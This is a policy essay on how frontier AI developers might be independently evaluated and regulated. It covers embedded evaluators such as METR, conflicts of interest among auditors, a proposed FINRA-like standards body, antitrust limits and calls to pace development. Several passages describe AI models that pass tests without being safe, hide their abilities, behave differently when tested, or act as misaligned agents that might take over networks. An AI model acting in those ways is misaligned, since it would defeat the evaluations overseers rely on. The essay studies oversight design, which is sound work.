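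AI evaluators have no equivalent of the accounting rules against which an accountant can check a company's books. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on an alignment test may have learned only to do well on that test.

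Outsiders can still check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR (2026) did this in May for the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI's role in research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models. METR found that the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing made it weak evidence about the overall level of risk, and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This public criticism was useful, but it did not establish whether the models were safe. In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR explained that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight.

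### Who pays, and who can end the arrangement

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting the client. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit firm makes a profit of $5 million a year from one developer, and that a harsh report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. The harsh report would cost the firm an expected $2 million a year, while a lenient one would cost it nothing unless somebody later discovered the problem. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which approved the accounts of the energy company Enron, a client that paid it millions. Both firms collapsed.

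Transluce avoids this conflict by taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and office space. METR has other sources of money, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But METR also says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use. Evaluators like METR need that access to do their work, so a company can put pressure on them by threatening to withdraw it, even if it does not pay them.

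*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties to a client would probably have to withdraw.

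METR's record does not fit the strongest version of this criticism. METR publicly rejected the reasoning in part of Anthropic's risk report, and Anthropic gave it more access five months later. But a company that welcomes criticism one year may not welcome it the next, and METR cannot prevent that through its own conduct.

As a remedy, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all developers pay into a common fund, from which an independent body would pay the evaluators, so that no company pays the people who examine it. The fund would not protect evaluators' access, though. A contract would also have to specify who can dismiss them, on what grounds, and what they may publish if a company does so. OpenAI's right to approve Transluce's staff shows how hard it is to separate a company's security from its control over who evaluates it. OpenAI has good reason to screen people who will see its secrets,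 but it could use the same right to reject a critic.

### What outsiders may publish

METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

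Anthropic had required redactions that removed some of the supporting evidence. The chair of a British parliamentary committee asked why. White (2026), Anthropic's head in the UK and Ireland, replied that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster, and declined to give the committee the full report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

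The same work shows why an outsider needs to see private documents. Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the central estimate was just below two and the company considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but readers could not have known how close the company was to a factor of two.

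Evaluators can reduce the harm from redactions by disclosing whether the missing material matters, though readers still have to trust the evaluator. METR based its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) on access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and stated in it that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Apollo has a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI, and Transluce can disclose whether restrictions meaningfully affected its findings.

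Transluce accepted a more serious restriction. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although according to Axios these are the models that worried the staff. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to stop a release, will receive the complete findings, but the public may learn of a danger only after OpenAI has released the model.

### From finding to action

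Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Rosenbacke and colleagues support embedding evaluators but think the comparison overstates their power. A bank cannot cut off its supervisor's pay. The supervisor can also escalate through established steps, from a question to a warning to an order, and can finally freeze a product or require the bank to raise capital. An evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish has none of these powers.

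The proposed supervisor could forbid starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated level of capability, or letting autonomous agents work outside a closed test environment. Concerns would go first to a named senior manager, then to the board and then to an independent body, with a time limit at each stage. Whoever held the power to stop this work would not report to the chief executive.

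A contract could create this role without a new law, but a company facing a costly stop might withdraw from the contract or move the work elsewhere. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the stops take effect only once a set number of companies have signed, so that no company has to bind itself alone. They expect lasting oversight to need legislation.

Even a supervisor with legal powers may not use them fully. The Swiss regulator FINMA had expressed concerns about Credit Suisse for years and had used many of its powers, but not the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. AI evaluators would be more likely to hesitate, because it is hard to halt a project worth billions because of a technical test that nobody fully trusts.

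A company could take a smaller step now by promising to answer each finding in writing within a fixed time, either accepting it and giving a date for a remedy or explaining why it disagrees. Under such a promise, METR's criticism of the February risk report would have led to a public reply that others could judge, even though METR could not order Anthropic to change anything.

### Accrediting the auditors

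The accord's signatories are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, but the text does not define who qualifies. Avani Desai, chief executive of the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, calls this a critical gap and points out that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). One might choose a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that left out the main risks. Customers could then mistake a narrow finding for approval of the whole system.

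Desai wants auditors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business relationships, state their methods and have their work independently reviewed. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that rules would protect both the public and careful auditors, who face competitors that charge less for worse work. Without a minimum standard, a developer that wants only a certificate can choose the cheapest and least demanding firm, and other auditors may have to lower their standards to keep clients.

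Both have a commercial interest in such rules. Schellman sells accredited AI assessments, as Desai's article discloses. A-LIGN's profile *Patrick Sullivan* lists him as vice-president of strategy and innovation. The firm's services include audits against ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Rules that favoured accredited firms would probably bring both companies business, and could exclude non-profits such as METR that know frontier models better. Their criticism of the accord is still correct, because the accord contains no definition.

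An accreditation body typically examines an auditor's skills and procedures, reviews some of its work and can withdraw its approval. Accreditation would help investors and regulators who cannot judge an auditor directly, and the risk of losing it would discourage auditors from being lenient. A joint body such as SAFA could certify auditors, but if the developers controlled it, they would be choosing who may examine them.

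Accreditation would not solve the problem of criteria. An accreditor can confirm that an auditor is competent, has no conflicts of interest and follows its stated method, but not that the method detects a model that hides its abilities. Desai argues that AI audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. She cites a new service that combines an established audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Frequent tests suit systems that change often, because a yearly certificate could outlast the model it covered.

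Lawmakers face the same shortage of qualified auditors. The Chicago Tribune opinion column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) observes that the state's AI safety law requires an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. Filling the gap quickly is also risky. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important risks and protect AI companies more than people. A developer could use a weak but official certificate to answer critics or defend itself in court.

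### Checks on models in use

An audit before release covers the model as it was on that date. Afterwards the developer may replace the model or weaken its safeguards, and users may make it more capable by letting it reason for longer or connecting it to other tools. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines twenty ways to govern AI at inference time, when a trained model is answering requests or carrying out tasks. They fall into three groups: monitoring use, verifying what is running, and enforcing limits.

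Major providers already use the technology underlying fifteen of the twenty mechanisms. Ansari based the ratings on evidence from four vendors. A second rater checked seven of the mechanisms, agreeing exactly on five and differing by one point on the other two. The ratings are therefore fairly consistent, but the sample was small.

These mechanisms are much less ready for use against a company that wants to cheat. Ansari finds that they work only if the deployer (the organisation running the model) cooperates and the users have low to medium capabilities. None is adequate against a highly capable deployer with a state's resources. A dishonest deployer could lie about which model it was running, or tamper with attestation, a technical method of proving what software a computer is running. People who retrain a model can also remove its built-in safeguards.

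Ansari considers the mechanisms in four settings, including industry self-regulation, where the verification mechanisms have a problem. A frontier developer often runs its own models, so under pure self-regulation the company being examined also supplies the proof. If it controls the computers, the software and the certificate, the certificate adds little assurance beyond the company's own claim. A credible check needs a certifier that is independent of the developer, which could be a private body, and that can inspect the system and withdraw its approval.

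## A joint standards body for frontier AI

A joint standards body could do some tasks that developers cannot credibly do for themselves, such as deciding which auditors are competent. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have modelled theirs, SAFA, on FINRA. But FINRA relies on a law that requires brokers to join it and on a federal agency that can overrule it, and the three companies plan to start without either.

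### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit that lives mainly on its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) lists its main jobs as making and enforcing rules for Wall Street, watching each day's trading for manipulation and insider dealing, licensing brokers and resolving disputes. A brokerage firm deals with it in roughly this order:

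1. The firm registers with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and, if it deals with the public, almost always has to join FINRA. Its brokers must pass qualifying exams.
2. The firm pays its fees and comes under FINRA's rules. FINRA's staff draft these rules and its board approves them, but a new rule generally needs the SEC's approval as well.
3. Examiners inspect the firm's records. A broker who refuses to hand them over can lose the right to work in the industry.
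4. If the examiners find a breach, FINRA can fine, suspend or expel the firm.
5. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

In the mid-2020s FINRA had about 3,200 member firms and oversaw more than 600,000 brokers. It cost more than $1 billion a year to run, and its fines totaled tens of millions of dollars in a typical year. Exclusion is a more serious threat than fines, because participation in FINRA is "practically indispensable" for most firms, according to a Cato Institute article (2026).

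FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, according to Thomas (2026), *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*. A public governor cannot have a material business relationship with a member firm, while an industry governor must have a current or recent link to one. The public majority is meant to stop brokers from writing rules to suit themselves.

The SEC can also change or delete FINRA's rules and punish brokers directly. Congress expanded the SEC's powers in 1975, after experience had exposed gaps in the private bodies' work, and the Cato Institute describes a gradual shift of control from those bodies to the SEC.

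Congress has used similar arrangements for futures trading, the reliability of the electricity grid and horse racing. Thomas writes that in each case the industry pays, membership is mandatory and an agency can direct or veto what the private body does.

### Where FINRA has failed

SEC supervision did not prevent a serious failure in the 1990s at FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market hardly ever quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at the customers' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to enforce its own rules and concluded that dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to spend $100 million on better enforcement.

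Christie and Schultz could find the pattern because the dealers' prices were public. Outsiders have no comparable record of what AI developers see in their tests, so a lax AI body might escape notice for longer. The SEC could also order the association to reform, a power nobody would have over SAFA.

FINRA missed a large fraud. Allen Stanford, a financier, sold investors about $7 billion of certificates from a bank in Antigua through a brokerage firm that belonged to FINRA. FINRA had experienced examiners and legal access to the firm, but a special committee of its board found in 2009 that staff had not properly followed up several warnings they had received about the certificates years earlier.

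Some critics would abolish such bodies. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) recalls an earlier Examiner article that called the bodies opaque and unaccountable, an "administrative state inside the administrative state". The 2026 article still concludes that the model may suit frontier AI, which moves much faster than ordinary federal rule-making.

### Hassabis's framework

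The idea gained support in the summer of 2026 because both the companies and the government disliked the alternative. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's most powerful models, which forced the company to switch them off. Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI then agreed to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had vetted, until further talks and tests cleared it for public release.

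On 14 July, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed a standards body with federal oversight. The body would set benchmarks, and any organisation whose model reached them would count as a "Frontier Lab", regardless of its country or whether it let others download the model. Start-ups and universities with weaker models would be exempt.

Frontier labs would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The standards body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test the models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a developer would have to pass them before releasing a model in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

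The developers would help design the early tests. Hassabis wants the body to learn to write its own tests and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. He suggests updating the tests about every three months.

Under Hassabis's plan, participation would be voluntary at first. A developer with a worrying model would have the most reason to stay away during this period, and Hassabis offers it little incentive to join beyond prestige, which the leading companies already have. He also does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If developers had a say, they could delay that decision by disputing the tests.

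A review 30 days before release would also come too late for incidents during development, such as the Hugging Face break-in. Thomas goes further than Hassabis here and would require models to pass safety tests even if only the developer's own staff would use them.

Other developers welcomed the general idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Hassabis, Amodei and Altman all wanted outside testing and an American-led body that could limit access to dangerous systems. They disagreed about who should run it. Amodei had called for a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block unsafe models.

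### The White House proposal and the stalled order

Three days after Hassabis published his framework, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering something similar. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. The story, which Claims Journal reprinted, relied on unnamed sources, who said that banks that were worried about AI-assisted hacking would help set the standards alongside the technology companies. It was unclear how the body would be funded, what it would test and what the SEC would do.

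The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission supervises the private body that writes reliability standards for the grid, so Fortune (2026) was too narrow in describing the SEC as the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to bodies of this kind. The SEC has the most experience, but it regulates securities and has no staff who can judge whether a model could help make a pathogen.

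The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private body, according to 李's summary of The Information's reporting, which again relies on unnamed sources. The sources said the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang objected publicly. Stan attributes the stall to a lack of support inside the administration. Both accounts may be true, since the president listened to the two executives. The accord the two promoted in late September created neither a regulator nor a standards body.

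An executive order could not have produced a full copy of FINRA because, as Thomas explains, only Congress can make membership compulsory, give the body's rules the force of law and create a permanent exception to antitrust law for cooperation on safety. Until Congress passed a statute, the president could use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers. Federal agencies could refuse to buy from companies that ignored the agreement's standards, which would give membership some commercial value.

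### What is known about SAFA

OpenAI publicly confirmed in September that the project exists and traced the idea to Hassabis's proposal, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else reported about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information for its article of 24 September, including its provisional name, its planned launch date and the decision not to have government oversight. Later articles mostly repeat that account, so they add little independent support. The companies had not publicly set out SAFA's rules or powers by early December.

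李 describes SAFA's planned remit most fully. SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, and set qualifications for auditors. It would also turn the companies' earlier promises into specific practices, which could be its most useful task because the companies never defined what would count as keeping their 2023 pledges.

The working group had discussed candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. The names for the leadership included:

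- Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Trump's White House until June 2026
- Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor.

The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, a director of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises the government's testing centre. Some of the people on the list had not been approached, and others may have dropped out. 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026), another Chinese report, states that the companies had contacted Krishnan about the chief executive's job.

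Both scientific candidates know the field well, but either would have a conflict of interest. SAFA would decide which auditors are qualified, and METR would be a likely applicant. Christiano helps govern the foundation that controls one of SAFA's founders. Most people who understand frontier models have worked for or with a developer, so SAFA would need rules on when its officers must stand aside.

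The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department and formerly called the US AI Safety Institute, already tests some frontier models. SAFA's planners had not decided whether SAFA would run tests as well, but some of them thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted SAFA to add to its work. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*).

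It matters whether SAFA adds to CAISI's tests or replaces them, because CAISI does not depend on the developers for its budget. If SAFA's testing gave Congress a reason to let CAISI shrink, the country could have more tests but less independent knowledge of what the models can do. Thomas and OpenAI favor building on CAISI's expertise to create a public supervisor, which would sit above a body like SAFA rather than beside it.

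The table sets SAFA beside the two models it draws on.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers who deal with the public | Open to developers whose models reach set benchmarks; voluntary at first | Voluntary, with terms undecided |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Access to models | Not applicable; examiners can demand a firm's records | Up to 30 days before release | Undecided |
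| Sanctions | Fines, suspension and expulsion | None at first; later, no US release for a model that fails | None announced |
| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight, with no agency named | None |

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, though SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA itself would set that threshold, which critics quoted in 李's account fear could shut competitors out. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the 2023 industry body, doubted that SAFA would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation.

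### Five design problems

A week after the Bessent plan became public, the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank, published advice on how to build such a body. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy argue that copying FINRA's form is the easy part. Nguyen has held a senior AI post at the National Security Agency, and Tabassi has held one at the federal standards institute. The three identify five problems that FINRA's example does not settle.

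Independence comes first, because the industry would pay. A board with a public majority helps, but Nguyen and colleagues report worries about "composition drift" at FINRA, where the public governors' own changing interests can pull the board away from public priorities. Their solution is to separate three jobs and the money for each:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry should pay for them.
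- Infrastructure is the shared equipment and software for testing. Developers could pay for it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks.
- Evaluation is the testing itself. Organisations with a record of public-interest work should do it, for example RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, together with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which specialises in civil rights.

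The division would stop a developer from paying the people who decide how dangerous its models are allowed to be. The industry would still have some influence, because whoever builds the testing equipment affects what evaluators can measure. Specialists who write a standard also need to hear quickly when a test is useless, and three separate organisations may be slower to share that information. The harder practical problem is finding outside money, since Congress could cut a public grant and private donors have their own interests.

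Thomas would instead keep the work in one body and change how the industry pays for it. Companies that sell computing power would pay a levy and pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that good engineers cost $1 million a year each, so if the body needed 200 of them, a levy of 0.1 per cent on $200 billion of computing would cover their pay. No developer could then threaten to withhold its contribution, although the industry could still lobby Congress to lower the rate.

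A joint standards body for AI would face national security risks that FINRA does not face in overseeing brokers. An evaluator might find that a model can break into the software that runs a power grid, and publishing the details would help attackers. The body would also have early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it a prime target for foreign spies.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure. In the power-grid example, the public would learn the model's rating, the developer would learn which safeguards had failed, and only people with security clearance would see how the attack worked. A small group inside the intelligence services could tell the evaluators about current threats but would not write the tests. Nguyen and colleagues want these limits defined before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more and more without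 them. A developer or an agency could still use secrecy to hide an embarrassing result, so someone with clearance and no stake in the model would have to review what the public does not see.

Nguyen and colleagues doubt that allied governments would accept a body funded by American companies as the judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust one that studies hacking and pathogens but ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They would reserve seats for allies and public-interest groups and protect funding for assessments of people's rights.

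A wider membership has drawbacks. The strength of Hassabis's plan is its narrow technical focus, and a board that must weigh employment and privacy alongside biological weapons may take longer over all of them. Thomas would give foreign companies no vote, because their staff could not get clearance for the most sensitive tests. Foreign firms already list their shares in New York under rules they did not help write. Google has suggested that each country eventually test its own companies' models and recognise other countries' approvals, which would give allies a role without a seat on the American board.

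The body would need access to models as well as experts, because experts can do little without a model to examine. Developers currently grant access one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers commit both money and access for several years in a single agreement, so that they could not quietly withdraw either after a bad report. The agreement would also cover models kept inside the company. FINRA already has the same protection by law.

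Most of the experts work for the developers. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships in return for service, stable careers and conflict-of-interest rules, so that evaluators do not treat the job as a step towards one at OpenAI or Google. Thomas adds a licence for safety officers inside the companies. An officer who signed off a false evaluation could lose the licence, and one who left after a dispute would keep it at the next employer. Neither proposal would produce many experienced evaluators by early 2027, when SAFA is supposed to be running.

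Measurement may be the hardest of the five, because even a well-funded and independent body could not solve it. Models quickly reach the top scores on existing tests, evaluators often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate goes out of date when the developer changes the model.

Evaluators can miss dangerous behaviour that occurs only rarely. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 attempts at a task, an evaluator who runs the task 300 times has a 74 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. The evaluator would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and a popular model handles far more tasks than that every day. These figures hold only if the model behaves the same way under test as in use, which evaluators cannot take for granted.

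Nguyen and colleagues would therefore certify a developer's procedures and continuous monitoring instead of a single model on a single day, and would describe early results as provisional. This approach is more honest than a pass mark that nobody can defend, but like Responsible Care, it risks approving a management system that does not work. The body would also need to keep testing models, and withdraw a certificate when good procedures produced a dangerous model.

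### The warning from credit ratings

The best-known failure of private checking also comes from finance. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that packaged home loans into bonds paid rating agencies to grade the bonds. A bank that expected a poor grade from one agency could go to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Many bonds with the highest grade later failed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

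A single compulsory body would avoid part of this problem. Brokers pay FINRA but cannot choose a gentler regulator, so FINRA does not lose fees to a rival when it is strict. SAFA is more like the rating agencies because a member could leave, and its plan for auditors resembles them even more. If SAFA approved ten audit firms and let each developer pick one, the firms would compete for the developers' business much as the rating agencies did. SAFA could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself and setting their fees.

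Graham Steele (2026), a former Treasury official, draws on lessons from finance to argue that a self-regulatory organisation could be one part of AI regulation but never the whole of it. Steele wrote the article, *Financial Crises Teach Us…*, for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and wants to regulate AI without locking in a system that favours a few established companies and their investors.

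The best answer to Steele is that public regulators have weaknesses too. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator under White House control. Thomas points out that since the Supreme Court's decision in Trump v. Slaughter, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. Under those conditions, only a private board could protect technical judgements from a change of administration. The sudden freeze on Anthropic's models in June shows that political interference is a practical concern.

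This reply supports having a private body, but not relying on one alone. Thomas's design includes a public supervisor that approves every rule, can punish developers directly and can sanction the body for neglecting its work. SAFA as reported has none of this, so it falls short of what both Thomas and Steele recommend.

### Whether the courts would allow it

Giving a private body public power raises a constitutional question in the United States. *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law, examines that question. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), Frazier accepts that there is a serious case for delegation because the government has less expertise than the developers, its procedures are slow, and other countries may trust an independent evaluator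 more than an American agency. But Frazier considers the case incomplete because private regulation under outside audit has repeatedly failed and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate.

The main barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, under which Congress may not give government power to a private group that answers to nobody in government. Courts have accepted FINRA's role for decades because the SEC supervises it. More recent cases have dealt with how much supervision is enough.

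Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for horse racing under the Federal Trade Commission's oversight. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down the law because the commission could not rewrite the authority's rules, and Congress quickly amended it to give the commission that power. In 2024 a different appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm, until the SEC had the chance to review the decision.

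Supporters can answer Frazier by building these limits into the statute. Thomas would require the supervising agency's approval for every rule, let the agency edit rules if it states its reasons, and give it its own enforcement power. A developer could appeal to the agency and then to a court. A body set up this way would resemble FINRA closely enough to have a good chance of surviving.

Agency oversight would sacrifice some of the speed and independence that make a private body attractive. If the agency can rewrite every rule, a president who controls the agency can influence the body's work, which is why Thomas would restrict edits to listed subjects and allow developers to challenge them in court. The Alpine case also raises a problem of timing. A broker can usually keep trading during a review without putting the public in much danger, but a model that is breaking into other companies'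 systems has to be stopped within hours. The agency would therefore need staff who could confirm an emergency order the same day, or the legal power to issue one itself.

SAFA largely avoids the constitutional question because it would exercise no government power. A developer that disagreed with it could refuse to join. If Congress later made SAFA's approval a condition of selling a model, as Hassabis proposes for his own standards body, the courts would ask whether anyone in government could overrule SAFA, and the current plan gives no one in government that power.

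## Agreements between competitors and the limits of competition law

Companies that hold one another to safety rules must also comply with antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it does not apply to a company acting alone. Anthropic can slow its own research, but it takes a legal risk if it agrees with OpenAI that both will slow down.

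Courts judge agreements between competitors in two main ways. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, harm buyers so reliably that courts condemn them without asking why the companies made them. Lawyers call these per se violations. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason and ask whether the companies have enough power to affect the market, how the agreement harms competition, and whether its benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Companies that lose may have to pay their victims three times the damage.

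A good motive does not necessarily protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe structures, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. One of the antitrust experts who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks this case may prevent agencies and courts from weighing gains in safety against lost competition.

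### Four kinds of cooperation

Sharing information about threats carries the least legal risk. One common threat is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a rival's better model. Each victim sees only the attacks on its own service, so companies can detect a campaign sooner if they compare suspicious accounts and network addresses. A court would probably apply the rule of reason to this sharing and find little harm to competition, unless the companies also exchanged prices or launch plans.

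Companies are still cautious. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had kept its members from discussing how to counter distillation, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Its authors helped to develop a bill on the subject, so they have a stake in showing that the law is an obstacle. They concede that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also keep the companies from cooperating.

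Agreeing on common tests is usually lawful too. In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (The Monopoly Problem, 2026), the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp counts about 600 private standard-setting organisations in the United States. Courts apply the rule of reason to them unless the standard is a cover for a cartel. In a case about commercial refrigerators, a court held that a manufacturer whose design had failed must show either discrimination or that the organisation's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

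Members may rig the standard. Hovenkamp describes how makers of steel electrical conduit told their allies in a fire-safety association to vote against plastic conduit, whatever its merits. The association later reversed its decision under threat of antitrust action, and plastic conduit spread rapidly. AI developers that sell access to closed models could similarly write a test that a downloadable model would fail regardless of how dangerous it was.

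Agreeing not to release models that fail a test is riskier, because it keeps products off the market. Hovenkamp still thinks that members of a standards body may agree not to deploy a product that the body has identified as unsafe. A court would ask whether the test was objective and applied equally to everyone. The companies would face greater legal risk if they also pressed cloud providers to cut off a developer outside the group, because a court could treat that as a boycott.

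A fixed waiting period is harder to defend than a safety test because it delays safe models as well as dangerous ones. For example, developers might all agree to offer new models with strong hacking abilities only to trusted partners for the first three months. Just Security warns that this kind of coordination could resemble an agreement to limit output, which is potentially a per se violation.

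An agreement to slow development carries the greatest legal risk, because the companies would stop competing to build better models, which is what many customers want most. Hovenkamp expects that a private agreement whose only purpose was to restrain innovation would probably fail in court, although a serious enough threat might change the judges' minds. Judges have reason to be wary of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was right, the agreement delayed a technology that would have protected the public.

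### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. On 12 September, Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of badly aligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

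Amodei does not propose to halt training. By pacing he means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models and that outside evaluators confirm it. He believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, and governments require companies that have not volunteered to do the same.
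2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledges that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support.
3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. However, none of their replies set a limit on speed or a date for one. Amodei and Altman committed their companies only to the first step. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Altman also told employees OpenAI was considering slowing development. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis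 Hassabis approved of the direction but said the details still needed work.

OpenAI had delayed its Astra model the week before the essay to strengthen its safeguards. A company can delay a model on its own without any antitrust problem, but it alone bears the disadvantage, as in the race models.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. A legal limit would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because Congress rather than the companies would set it. American law also generally lets competitors lobby together for a statute, even one that would restrict competition.

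### What somebody would have to measure

A promise to slow down is worth little unless others can tell whether a company has kept it. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested checking this partly with pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Each company would promise not to cross a common limit, based on loss and other measurements, until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

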